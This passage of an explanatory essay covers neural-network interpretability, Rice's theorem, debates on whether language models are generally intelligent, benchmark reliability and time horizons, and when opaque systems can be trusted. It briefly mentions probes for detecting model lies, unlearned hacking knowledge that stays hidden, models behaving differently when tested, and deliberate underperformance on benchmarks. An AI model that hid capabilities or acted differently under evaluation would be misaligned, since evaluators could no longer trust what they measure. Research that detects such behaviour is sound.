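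Early results were encouraging, such as a feature for "God" in a very small language model. But according to Astral Codex Ten, by 2024 and 2025 researchers were finding that the features were vaguer than they had seemed. The "God" feature might respond to any text with a religious or awestruck tone, or to text with no obvious connection to God. Different teams studying the same model also found different features. Even networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, could yield features that scored well on the usual measures.

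### The dispute over how much to explain

Autoencoders were also disappointing as practical tools. They generally did no better than simpler methods, such as the linear probe, at tasks like detecting lies. To make a probe for cats, researchers record a network's activity on many texts about cats and take the average. With three neurons, the average might be 0.8, 0 and 0.35. To test a new text, they multiply each neuron's activity by its average and add up the results. Activity of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3 scores about 0.67, so the text is probably about cats, whereas activity of 0.1, 0.9 and 0 scores only 0.08. The probe doesn't explain how the network recognizes cats or what it does with that information, but someone who only wants to detect the topic may not need to know.

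In December 2025 Nanda, who by then led an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, announced with colleagues that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They would instead choose practical problems in AI safety, try the simplest method first, and judge their work by whether it helped. Nanda had earlier helped produce one of the most complete explanations of any network, but the team had found that autoencoders did worse than linear probes at recognizing harmful requests, and thought a partial understanding could be useful much sooner than a complete one.

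Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious goal in an essay a few days later. He compared it to debugging, where a programmer has to find the cause of a fault, not just make the symptom go away, to tell whether a repair will work in new situations. Gao also thought progress was still possible, partly because of his own work on networks that are easier to read from the start.

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero, so that each unit had few connections. One of these networks learned to close quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers could follow the whole calculation. One unit detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double, and an attention step copied the type to the end of the text. When they disabled everything else in the network, it could still do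 the task. But such networks need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of equal ability, which currently makes it too expensive to build a leading model this way.

The two positions are partly compatible, since a practical project can reveal a mechanism and a full explanation can have practical uses. They differ mainly on how much time is available. If very capable systems arrive before anyone can explain them fully, simple detectors will be more useful than an unfinished theory, although detectors find only what someone has thought to look for.

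### Whether neurons are readable after all

Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gave the ambitious side new hope in October 2026. Cammarata, who works for the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped popularize the view that neurons mix unrelated concepts. He now argues that he and others misread the evidence for it.

The cat-and-car neuron is one of his examples. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* explains that cats' faces and the fronts of cars both contain a pointed, V-shaped outline. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. So it seems to detect a shape that researchers hadn't thought of, which makes it a case of missing concepts rather than arbitrary mixing.

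Cammarata thinks most of the other apparent mixtures develop as a neuron adds related uses during training. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy" and came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably think its inputs had nothing in common. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. He found at least 99% of the neurons in the new version's last layer readable, compared with almost none in the original.

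A neuron's "poles" are the positive and negative sides of its activity. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI counted only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, as readable.

Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. They come from different models, and Cammarata judged them by different standards. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a somewhat better comparison. Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL with newer tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points, so the larger uncertainty is over what counts as one meaning. For example,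 a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges that whether this counts as one meaning or several depends on how broadly one defines a meaning and how much weak activity one ignores.

Other studies support part of the claim with more precise tests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, so researchers need no more neurons than features to trace how a model reaches an answer. This removes one of the main reasons for training an autoencoder.

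*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a Goodfire study co-written by Cammarata, examined another open model. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity on each run, and the model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. Researchers can therefore concentrate on the strong activity, which is also the easiest to describe. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, another model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from a random passage 95% of the time. This test is fairly easy, because a random passage will seldom resemble the right one. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activity with a simulation based on its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The descriptions therefore capture most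 of what these neurons do when strongly active, but they leave out a substantial part, and the researchers accept that some neurons mix concepts.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron was active both for a question about password-cracking software and for a question about the Gospels. In both cases it made the word "John" more likely, because the software is called John the Ripper and the Gospel was John's. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

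Neurons have some practical value too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search does, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They also used neurons to study models that had supposedly "unlearned" dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, which would be hard to discover by questioning the model.

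Nanda called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely, and doubts that explaining neurons one at a time can guarantee a complete picture. He suggests that a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless in general, yet form part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. The example is fanciful, but explaining neurons individually can indeed miss what they do in combination. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and so about 3.3 million poles. If 2% of the poles remain unexplained, that leaves more than 60,000, and the number of possible combinations is vastly larger.

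The new findings make language models less opaque. Researchers now have much better concepts for a model's individual parts than they had in 2023, and they can study those parts without building an autoencoder first. But they still can't use the parts to explain most of a large model's behaviour.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some people go further than Nanda and argue that mathematics makes a complete guarantee impossible. They usually rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property of what a program does, rather than how its code is written, that some programs have and others lack. Rice proved that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the property holds.

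Suppose a company sold a checker that could examine any program and always determine correctly whether it would ever print the word "attack". The following argument shows that the checker cannot exist:

1. Take any program P. Write a new program Q that runs P with its output hidden, and then prints "attack" if P finishes.
2. If P eventually finishes, Q prints "attack". If P runs forever, Q never prints anything.
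3. Running the checker on Q would therefore reveal whether P ever finishes.
4. Turing's work of 1936 implies that no program can determine this for every P, so no such checker is possible.

The last step holds because, for any supposed predictor, somebody could write a program that makes its prediction wrong. The program would apply the predictor to its own code and then do the opposite, running forever if the prediction is that it will finish and stopping if the prediction is that it will run forever.

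In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used similar reasoning to argue that no program can reliably determine whether any given superintelligent machine would harm people. They are right that no checker can do this for every possible program, but people who want to use one particular AI system don't need one that can.

Some programs are easy to analyse. A program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will clearly never print "attack". Engineers have also proved that certain compilers and operating-system kernels do what their specifications require. A checker that sometimes reports that it cannot decide can still be useful if every answer it does give is right. The addition network is easier still to check, because a computer can quickly try all 12,769 pairs of numbers.

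Rice's theorem also assumes that programs can use unlimited time and memory. A transformer does a limited amount of calculation for each token and accepts a limited length of text, so the theorem doesn't rule out testing its next token for every possible input. A computer could do this in principle, but there are far too many inputs to test in practice. With 100,000 different tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible texts of only 1,000 tokens.

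Rice's theorem applies to hand-written programs and brain emulations as much as to transformers, so a more brain-like design would not avoid it. Engineers can still design a particular system to be easier to analyse, as Gao and colleagues did by setting most of the weights to zero.

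## Whether behaviour alone can show general intelligence

Researchers can't yet read enough of a large language model's insides to tell whether it is generally intelligent, so people have to judge mainly by what it does. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), an article in the journal Nature, argues that this is enough and that the answer is yes. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin works on the theory of machine learning, and Leon Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist. Their argument has roughly this form:

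1. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do. Nobody looks inside a colleague's head first.
2. It would be unfair to demand more evidence from a machine than from a person.
3. Current language models do things that would convince us if a person did them.
4. Therefore, current language models are generally intelligent.

They define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They accept that there is no sharp threshold and that no single test can establish it. Instead, evidence accumulates, as it does when we get to know somebody.

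Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego sort this evidence into three tiers, according to Erika Johnson of the same university. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. The middle is expert work, such as winning gold medals in academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. In February 2026, the four thought that the best models had reached the lower two tiers, and that general intelligence didn't require the highest.

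The lowest tier is weak evidence by itself. In a 2025 version of Turing's imitation game, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the real person. The model can hardly have been more human than the people it was compared with, so the judges must have been responding partly to style. The argument therefore depends mostly on what models can do at the expert tier and above.

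Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* collects replies from philosophers. Will Conner suggests that general intelligence may require a system to form new goals in unfamiliar situations. Chen and colleagues had compared language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when asked, but Conner thinks this comparison is too brief to settle the matter. If some human tasks require forming goals, a system that can't form them will fail those tasks, and these failures will count against it like any others. Daniel Story objects that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then accuse critics of a human-centred bias for holding machines to human abilities. This is a fair complaint about the wording, but it does little to weaken the inference from behaviour to general intelligence.

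### The lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold an intelligent conversation without any intelligence of its own. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Each time somebody types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with exactly the same exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine would pass any typed test that was short enough, although it only searches a list. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on which answers it gives.

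The philosopher Tim Maudlin uses the same example against Chen and colleagues. He says that nobody would call such a table intelligent at all, and that only the people who programmed it were intelligent.

The table would have to be enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a text of 100 words, which takes less than a minute to say, could take 50,000^100 forms, or about 10^470. Most of these would be nonsense, so the programmers could leave them out. But even if only ten words made sense at each point, 10^100 texts would remain, far more than the 10^80 or so atoms in the observable universe.

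Maudlin replies that the table's size doesn't matter, because the example is about concepts. He is right if the claim is that intelligence is nothing more than the right behaviour, since a single conceivable exception refutes that claim, however large the exception is. But Chen and colleagues need only the weaker claim that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence. Footprints in snow are good evidence that somebody walked past, even though the wind could conceivably have carved them. Nobody could build the table, so no machine that people ever test will be one.

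The size also limits which machines people can build. A table of sums for every pair of 20-digit numbers would need 10^40 entries, but a child who has learned the hundred sums of single digits and how to carry can do them all. Any real machine that answers well over a huge range of questions must likewise have methods far shorter than a list of the answers. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each holds 1.6 trillion bits, which is enough to memorize a lot of text but far too little to store the table. The unit that Anthropic found in Claude, which helped with the same piece of addition in quite different settings, is one example of such a method.

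Maudlin also answers that once we know an unintelligent system could behave intelligently, it is an open question how large such a system must be, and that language models prove it can be much smaller than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which the example was meant to help show. The table seems unintelligent because people worked out every answer beforehand and the machine only retrieves them. When a language model solves a problem that nobody has solved before, no person has worked out the answer for it.

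Anyone who defines general intelligence purely as ability has to accept the odd result that the lookup table has it, since the table could do whatever a person could do by typing. But no task would be unfamiliar to the table, because its programmers would already have considered every one. A tester can make sure that a task is unfamiliar to a real system by writing the task after training has ended.

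### Whether a system's origin is evidence

Maudlin also argues that we should consider how a system came about when interpreting its behaviour. A shopper can tell at a glance that the fruit in a grocer's grew on a plant. If the shopper learned that many people had been making convincing imitations, a glance would no longer be enough, although the fruit looked the same. Similarly, we know that another person has a human brain and isn't secretly reading answers from a phone, whereas we know that a language model was built by engineers. Maudlin thinks it is good reasoning, not bias, to draw different conclusions from the same behaviour in the two cases.

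This is correct as a rule about evidence. For example, a teacher might think before an exam that there is a 50% chance that a student knows the subject. A student who knows it would have an 80% chance of a perfect score, and one who doesn't would have a 1% chance. If the student gets a perfect score, the teacher should be about 99% sure that the student knows the subject, because 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, and 0.4 ÷ 0.405 is about 0.99. If the teacher then learns that the student saw the answers the night before, the estimate should go back to 50%, because a student who doesn't know the subject would also have had an 80% chance of a perfect score after seeing the answers.

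Language models are trained on a large share of everything people have published, including many old exams with their answers. A high mark on a published exam is therefore weaker evidence of ability in a model than in a person. Prior exposure weakens the evidence a lot for textbook problems, slightly for newly written ones, and not at all for problems no one had solved.

Another reader asked Maudlin whether a system very different from a human could ever count as intelligent based on its performance alone, and he said it could not. On his view, we call others intelligent when we have good reason to think they do something like what we do, in a similar way. This makes intelligence partly a matter of method, so someone who uses the word this way can consistently accept that a machine does everything a person can do and still deny that it is intelligent.

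It is unclear how similar a system's method has to be to ours. Maudlin would more readily credit a silicon alien with general intelligence than a language model, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. But the alien's thinking might have less in common with ours than the language model's does, since the model learned from what people wrote. A system's origin is only indirect evidence about its method, and this evidence matters less as researchers get better at examining the method itself.

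### Whether the training objective explains the behaviour

In *AI and the human mind* (2026), a reply in Nature, Alfredo Vannacci objects that Chen and colleagues treat both people and language models as black boxes, when only the human mind is one. Nobody fully understands how the mind produces behaviour, so we have no rival explanation when we call a person intelligent. He says we do have a rival explanation for language models, because people designed them and know that they operate by statistical optimization of token prediction. He thinks this principle explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence or understanding. He accepts that artificial general intelligence is possible, but says that establishing it would require finding behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

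Vannacci is right that the training objective explains some of what models do, such as why GPT-4 was better at counting to 30 than to 29. But the objective of predicting the next token doesn't specify how a network does it. Nanda's and Zhong's networks, for example, learned modular addition by different methods. The objective also can't explain why some models now prove theorems, when a 2019 language model with the same basic objective could barely stay on topic. Companies also train today's models further with reinforcement learning.

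Bergen makes the same point about his own field: "we do not understand why we were successful". Biologists are in a similar position with people. They know that natural selection favoured ancestors who left more offspring, but that doesn't explain how a person solves a crossword.

Vannacci's standard of proof would also mean that people lose their claim to intelligence if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, because no human behaviour would then go beyond what the brain's known mechanism could account for. But a full explanation of how a system proves theorems wouldn't show that it lacks the ability to prove them.

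### Why tests made for people can mislead

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the Nature article, criticises the question more than the answer, and objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". A yes-or-no answer does leave out a lot, because a system's peak ability (how hard a problem it can solve), breadth (how wide a range of tasks it can do) and reliability (how often it succeeds at each) are separate.

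In people, different mental abilities tend to go together. The psychologist Charles Spearman found in 1904 that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and later studies found the same pattern across many other mental tests. This is why we can infer a lot about a person's abilities from a short test. For example, an employer doesn't check whether an applicant with a mathematics degree can count a few objects.

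An employer who treats a degree as evidence of other abilities is relying on how abilities go together in people. A system with a different design and education may not have the same pattern of strengths. It might pass degree-level exams and still miscount a few cups, so a test that works well for people can be a poor guide to what the system can do.

### Peak ability: the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof also covers a generalized form of the hypothesis. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Both versions are in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Other recent results include formally verified progress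 on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, and gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest.

Chen and colleagues put revolutionary discoveries in their highest tier, but said machines need not reach that tier to count as generally intelligent. Within a year, a model had helped make such a discovery, at least in mathematics.

A single success like this is enough to show peak ability, however many attempts failed first. Claude can't have copied the proof, because nobody had one, and luck doesn't produce tens of thousands of correct steps in a row. Alpöge guided the approach and deserves part of the credit, but mathematicians working without Claude had not found a proof in more than 160 years.

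The proof is much weaker evidence of anything else. It doesn't show how often Claude would solve other problems of similar difficulty, or how well Claude does at other kinds of work. The same issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter that praises the proof describes AIs as still "remarkably bad" at writing.

### Reliability: Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that most people find easy. The researchers, who work at Google, started with elementary mistakes by new models that users had posted on social media. They derived a list of basic skills from these mistakes, such as counting objects, doing simple arithmetic and following formatting instructions, and then wrote new questions that each tested one skill.

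A question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also had to be easy to explain, easy for someone without special knowledge, and absurd for a leading model to get wrong. Each qualifying question began a family of four closely related ones, and the finished exam has 544 questions in 136 families. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

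Kelly and colleagues gave the exam to 18 models and scored it in several ways. These are the results for the five best:

| What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|
| A right answer on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| At least one success in four tries | 100% |
| Consistent success, across repeated tries and the variants in a family | 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8% |

These models have the abilities in question (middle row) but don't always use them (last row). Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that was right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. But errors also add up this way in practice, when somebody gives a model the same kind of job every day. Among all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, so the weaker models were far less consistent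 than their best attempts would suggest.

Inconsistency is a bigger problem when nobody can predict where it will occur. One contributor to the Daily Nous discussion points out that philosophy professors can usually say which of their own answers are unreliable, while a language model's mistakes are hard to predict.

The exam probably makes models seem less reliable than they are on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already missed. Few people would answer all 544 questions without a mistake. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that models made significant progress over the previous six months, and invites the public to send in everyday questions that they still get wrong.

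Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with these errors than with questions about text and symbols, as one might expect if the models misread the picture before they start reasoning about it. These errors matter when models are used on photographs, but they are limited evidence against general intelligence, since blind people have it.

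### Time horizons

The best-known measure of progress in AI, the time horizon, combines difficulty with reliability. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The model itself may need only minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures this. METR first estimates how long a human expert takes on each task, usually by timing people. It then has the model attempt the same tasks, fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

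The curve is a logistic one, and on the usual assumption that difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, it has a simple form:

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^b

Here t is the time that a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of 8 hours and b = 1, the formula gives:

| Time a person needs | Odds of success | Chance of success |
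|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 32 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

Someone who needs the model to succeed 80% of the time should therefore give it tasks of up to 2 hours, not 8. METR also reports this stricter 80% horizon.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of around 110 minutes. It found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is growth of a little over three times a year. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or growth of about ten times a year, and the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

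The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. Few people can spare a day or more for a test, so METR often has to guess how long the longest tasks take people. In January, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had measured human times for only 5 of them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to include the uncertainty in human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. If METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, a 10-hour horizon could really be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR had left out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks were harder for people than the times from successful attempts suggested.

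How long a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of how difficult it is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared the two for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that took 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with human time. A model therefore needs to improve much less to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

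Even an exact time horizon would support claims only about certain kinds of work, mostly software. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out limits that METR had acknowledged in its original tasks. A computer could score all of them automatically, none involved working with or against other agents, and few had tight resource limits or penalties for mistakes. Witkin concludes that the measure is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. This goes too far, since a model that can do a day's programming unaided has an ability that employers pay for. But he is right that much office work lacks a clear test of success.

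Records from inside AI companies offer a check on benchmark results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents were completing 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This suggests a 50% horizon of around two or three hours on this work, about a tenth of METR's longest figure. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as proof that benchmarks dramatically overstate what AI can do in real conditions, and argues that the gap is widening. The two horizons aren't strictly comparable because the tasks and models differ, but measurement alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. The agents are also improving quickly at real work. In March, OpenAI's had completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the longer ones.

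### Breadth: the hardest to show

A claim to general intelligence depends above all on breadth, which success at proofs, programming tasks or a very hard exam cannot establish. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, is 41% mathematics, and physics, biology and computer science make up much of the rest (The Conversation, 2026). An employer could learn almost nothing from its scores about a system's ability in communication, project management or customer service.

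When evaluators compare different kinds of work, they find large differences in performance. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. METR's November report included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

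This is probably because reinforcement learning needs a quick and dependable signal of success, which a computer can supply for a proof or a program but not for a choice of research topic. If so, the abilities are uneven because some are easier to reward than others, and the gap may shrink as companies find ways to reward the rest. Kinniment and colleagues already see improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

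Some gaps affect a specific ability rather than a whole kind of work. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides visual perception into 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra scored highest in 11 of them and tied for first in 3 more, yet it trailed Qwen-3.8-Max, a Chinese model, at perceiving colour. Counting was the weakest ability, with scores between 4.6% and 27.5%, and it stayed weak in models that were better overall. On 62% of the counting questions, every model failed. A failure shared by all models is better evidence of a real gap than one model's poor score, which might be due to chance or deliberate underperformance.

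Uneven performance doesn't by itself count against a machine, because people are uneven too. *FlowBench* (2026) tested people and models on questions about a scene after they imagined something in it moving. People were right 84% of the time when the movement made no difference to the answer, and 68.5% when it did. On questions about which of two things was further away, they scored only 54% when the movement changed the answer, and every mistake was the answer that had been right before the movement. People correctly judged whether objects were within a stated distance of one another 71.3% of the time, compared with 85.6% for GPT-6 Astra, although people and models answered different selections of questions.

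If machines had written the first intelligence tests, the tests might have included many questions that people find hard, and human intelligence might not have seemed general. Chen and colleagues make a similar point with the octopus, which can control each of its eight arms independently. People can't, and nobody considers them less intelligent for it. But Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do what people can do, so a model that can't count doesn't make up for it by doing better on questions that people find hard.

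## When it is reasonable to trust a system nobody fully understands

To decide whether to use an AI system, a hospital or an employer needs to know whether they can trust it with a particular job. They don't have to settle whether it is generally intelligent. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, call trust in AI a contested construct and prefer to ask when it is reasonable to accept an output as adequate for a given task. Similarly, trusting a system here means relying on it for a stated task with good reason to expect that it will do the task well enough.

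How well a system must work before it is reasonable to trust it depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a translation program garbles one sentence in a hundred, it is reasonable to trust it with a foreign newspaper but dangerous to trust it with the label on a medicine, even though the program and the evidence about it are the same in both cases.

### Trusting a reliable process

Computational reliabilism is the view that people can be justified in believing a computer's output because a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can follow the process. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed it for computer simulations in 2018. It borrows from an older theory, associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, most people have little idea how their eyes work, but when they see a table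 in front of them, they are still justified in believing it is there.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the view to machine learning. A reliable system needs more than a good record so far. It must tend to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet. Nobody can observe a tendency directly, so Durán describes three kinds of evidence for it, which he calls reliability indicators:

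- Technical performance includes accuracy on new data, low error rates, and the use of methods that have worked well before.
- Scientific practice concerns whether the system's categories and assumptions fit established knowledge, and whether experts in the subject helped to build it.
- Social assessment covers debate, replication and testing by people other than the builders.

Durán argues that good technical performance isn't enough to justify trusting a system. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs, including some of people who were wanted for crimes or had been convicted. Given one photograph from that group and one from the rest, the network gave the first a higher score about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not simply memorized faces. Durán argues that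 nobody would be justified in believing that a person was a criminal because this network classified them as one. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted science links it to the curve of someone's mouth.

Durán also uses the case against the rival view, that justification comes from seeing how a system reached its output. Pointing to the facial measurements the network used, he argues, would only repeat how it got its answer, not give a reason to believe it. But looking inside the network might have revealed a reason to doubt the answer. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who teach a course on misleading uses of data, noticed that the non-criminals in the published examples seemed to be smiling faintly and the criminals did not. If the network had learned to detect smiles, knowing that would be an excellent reason to distrust it, and the shuffled labels could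 not have revealed it. Durán partly concedes this in a footnote.

A system's reliability also depends on which cases one counts. Suppose a diagnostic program correctly diagnoses 65% of patients with a rare blood disorder, who make up a tenth of the total, and 95% of the rest, for an overall rate of 92%. A doctor who correctly diagnoses 90% of each group is less reliable than the program overall but much more reliable for patients with the disorder. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, argues that there may be no obvious reason to prefer one way of grouping patients, so the advice to defer to whichever is more reliable often can't settle a disagreement.

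Durán accepts that a system may be reliable in some places but not others. By his account, IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but only a fraction of its recommendations in South Korea and Denmark came close to those of local doctors. He also admits that he has no rule for weighing one indicator against another. Computational reliabilism is therefore more of a checklist than a test a system can pass, though people assess hospitals and newspapers in much the same way.

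### The case for systems that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions and build readable ones instead. One of her examples was COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its owner keeps the formula secret. Rudin and her colleagues had found a short set of rules that was about as accurate on data from a Florida county. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anybody with more than three.

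Much of the value of those rules is that anyone can object to them. A defendant whose file wrongly lists a fourth offence can see at once that the error matters, but the same typing error might go unnoticed in a long COMPAS questionnaire.

Rudin also distrusts explanations that a second program produces for an opaque model after the fact. If the explanation matches the model's behaviour 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and nobody knows which cases those are. An explanation that always matched the model's behaviour could be used in place of the model.

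This argument is persuasive wherever a readable model works equally well, as it often does when the data are a short table of facts about each person. But nobody has a readable model that can draft a contract or prove a theorem. The sparse networks that Gao and colleagues built are easier to follow, but would take far too much computation to train at that scale. For general-purpose systems, the choice is mostly between relying on an opaque one and having none.

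In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) suggest that there is little need to insist that a neural network be interpretable where other methods provide independent checks on its results. The Event Horizon Telescope combines signals from radio dishes around the world to make pictures of black holes. Its data are so sparse that many pictures fit them, and a program has to choose one by making assumptions, for example about how smooth the image should be. The astronomers collect data faster than they can analyse them (the famous picture of 2019 used observations from 2017), so a fast neural network would be useful. Doboszewski and Elder think the astronomers should trust one only where these independent checks exist.

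Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when their errors are unrelated. If each method errs once in a hundred cases and the errors are unrelated, both are wrong together only once in ten thousand. If both learned from the same faulty simulation, their agreement is very weak evidence. Doboszewski and Elder see this danger in using a network to study our galaxy's central black hole, because the network would learn from simulations that astronomers don't fully understand. Asking one language model to check another has the same weakness, since models share some faults, such as miscounting objects in pictures.

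### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane didn't explain how it relieves pain until 1971. Psychiatrists have treated bipolar disorder with lithium for more than half a century and still disagree about why it works. Since 1962, US law has required a drug's maker to show in controlled trials that the drug is effective, but not to explain how it works. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London cited aspirin and lithium to argue that doctors should judge medical AI the same way, by how well it performs in careful trials.

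Randomization lets a trial show that a drug works even if nobody knows how. If chance decides which patients get the drug, the two groups should be alike in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so a large difference in how they fare must be due to the drug. A hospital could test a diagnostic program the same way, by using it for a random half of its patients and seeing which half did better. That would be much better evidence than the program's accuracy on old records.

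Still, the comparison with medicines has limits. A drug has a few approved uses, and a company can run a trial for each, but people ask a language model to do thousands of different jobs. AI companies also replace their models every few months, whereas every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule that was in the trial. And a model may behave differently because it is being tested, which a molecule can't do.

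Medicine also shows the danger of applying evidence beyond the group it came from. A West German company began selling thalidomide in 1957 as an unusually safe sedative, and doctors later prescribed it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies before the company withdrew it in 1961. Nobody had properly tested it in pregnancy, and its good record in other adults was no evidence that it was safe for unborn children. Researchers only began to work out how it causes the defects in 2010, but a proper test could have revealed the danger in time without that knowledge.

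### How much a clean record proves

A trial can also miss a harm because the harm is rare. Suppose 3,000 patients take a new drug and none of them suffers liver failure. If the risk were one in a thousand, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. So the trial gives fairly good evidence that the risk is no higher than one in a thousand, but almost no evidence about whether it is one in ten thousand.

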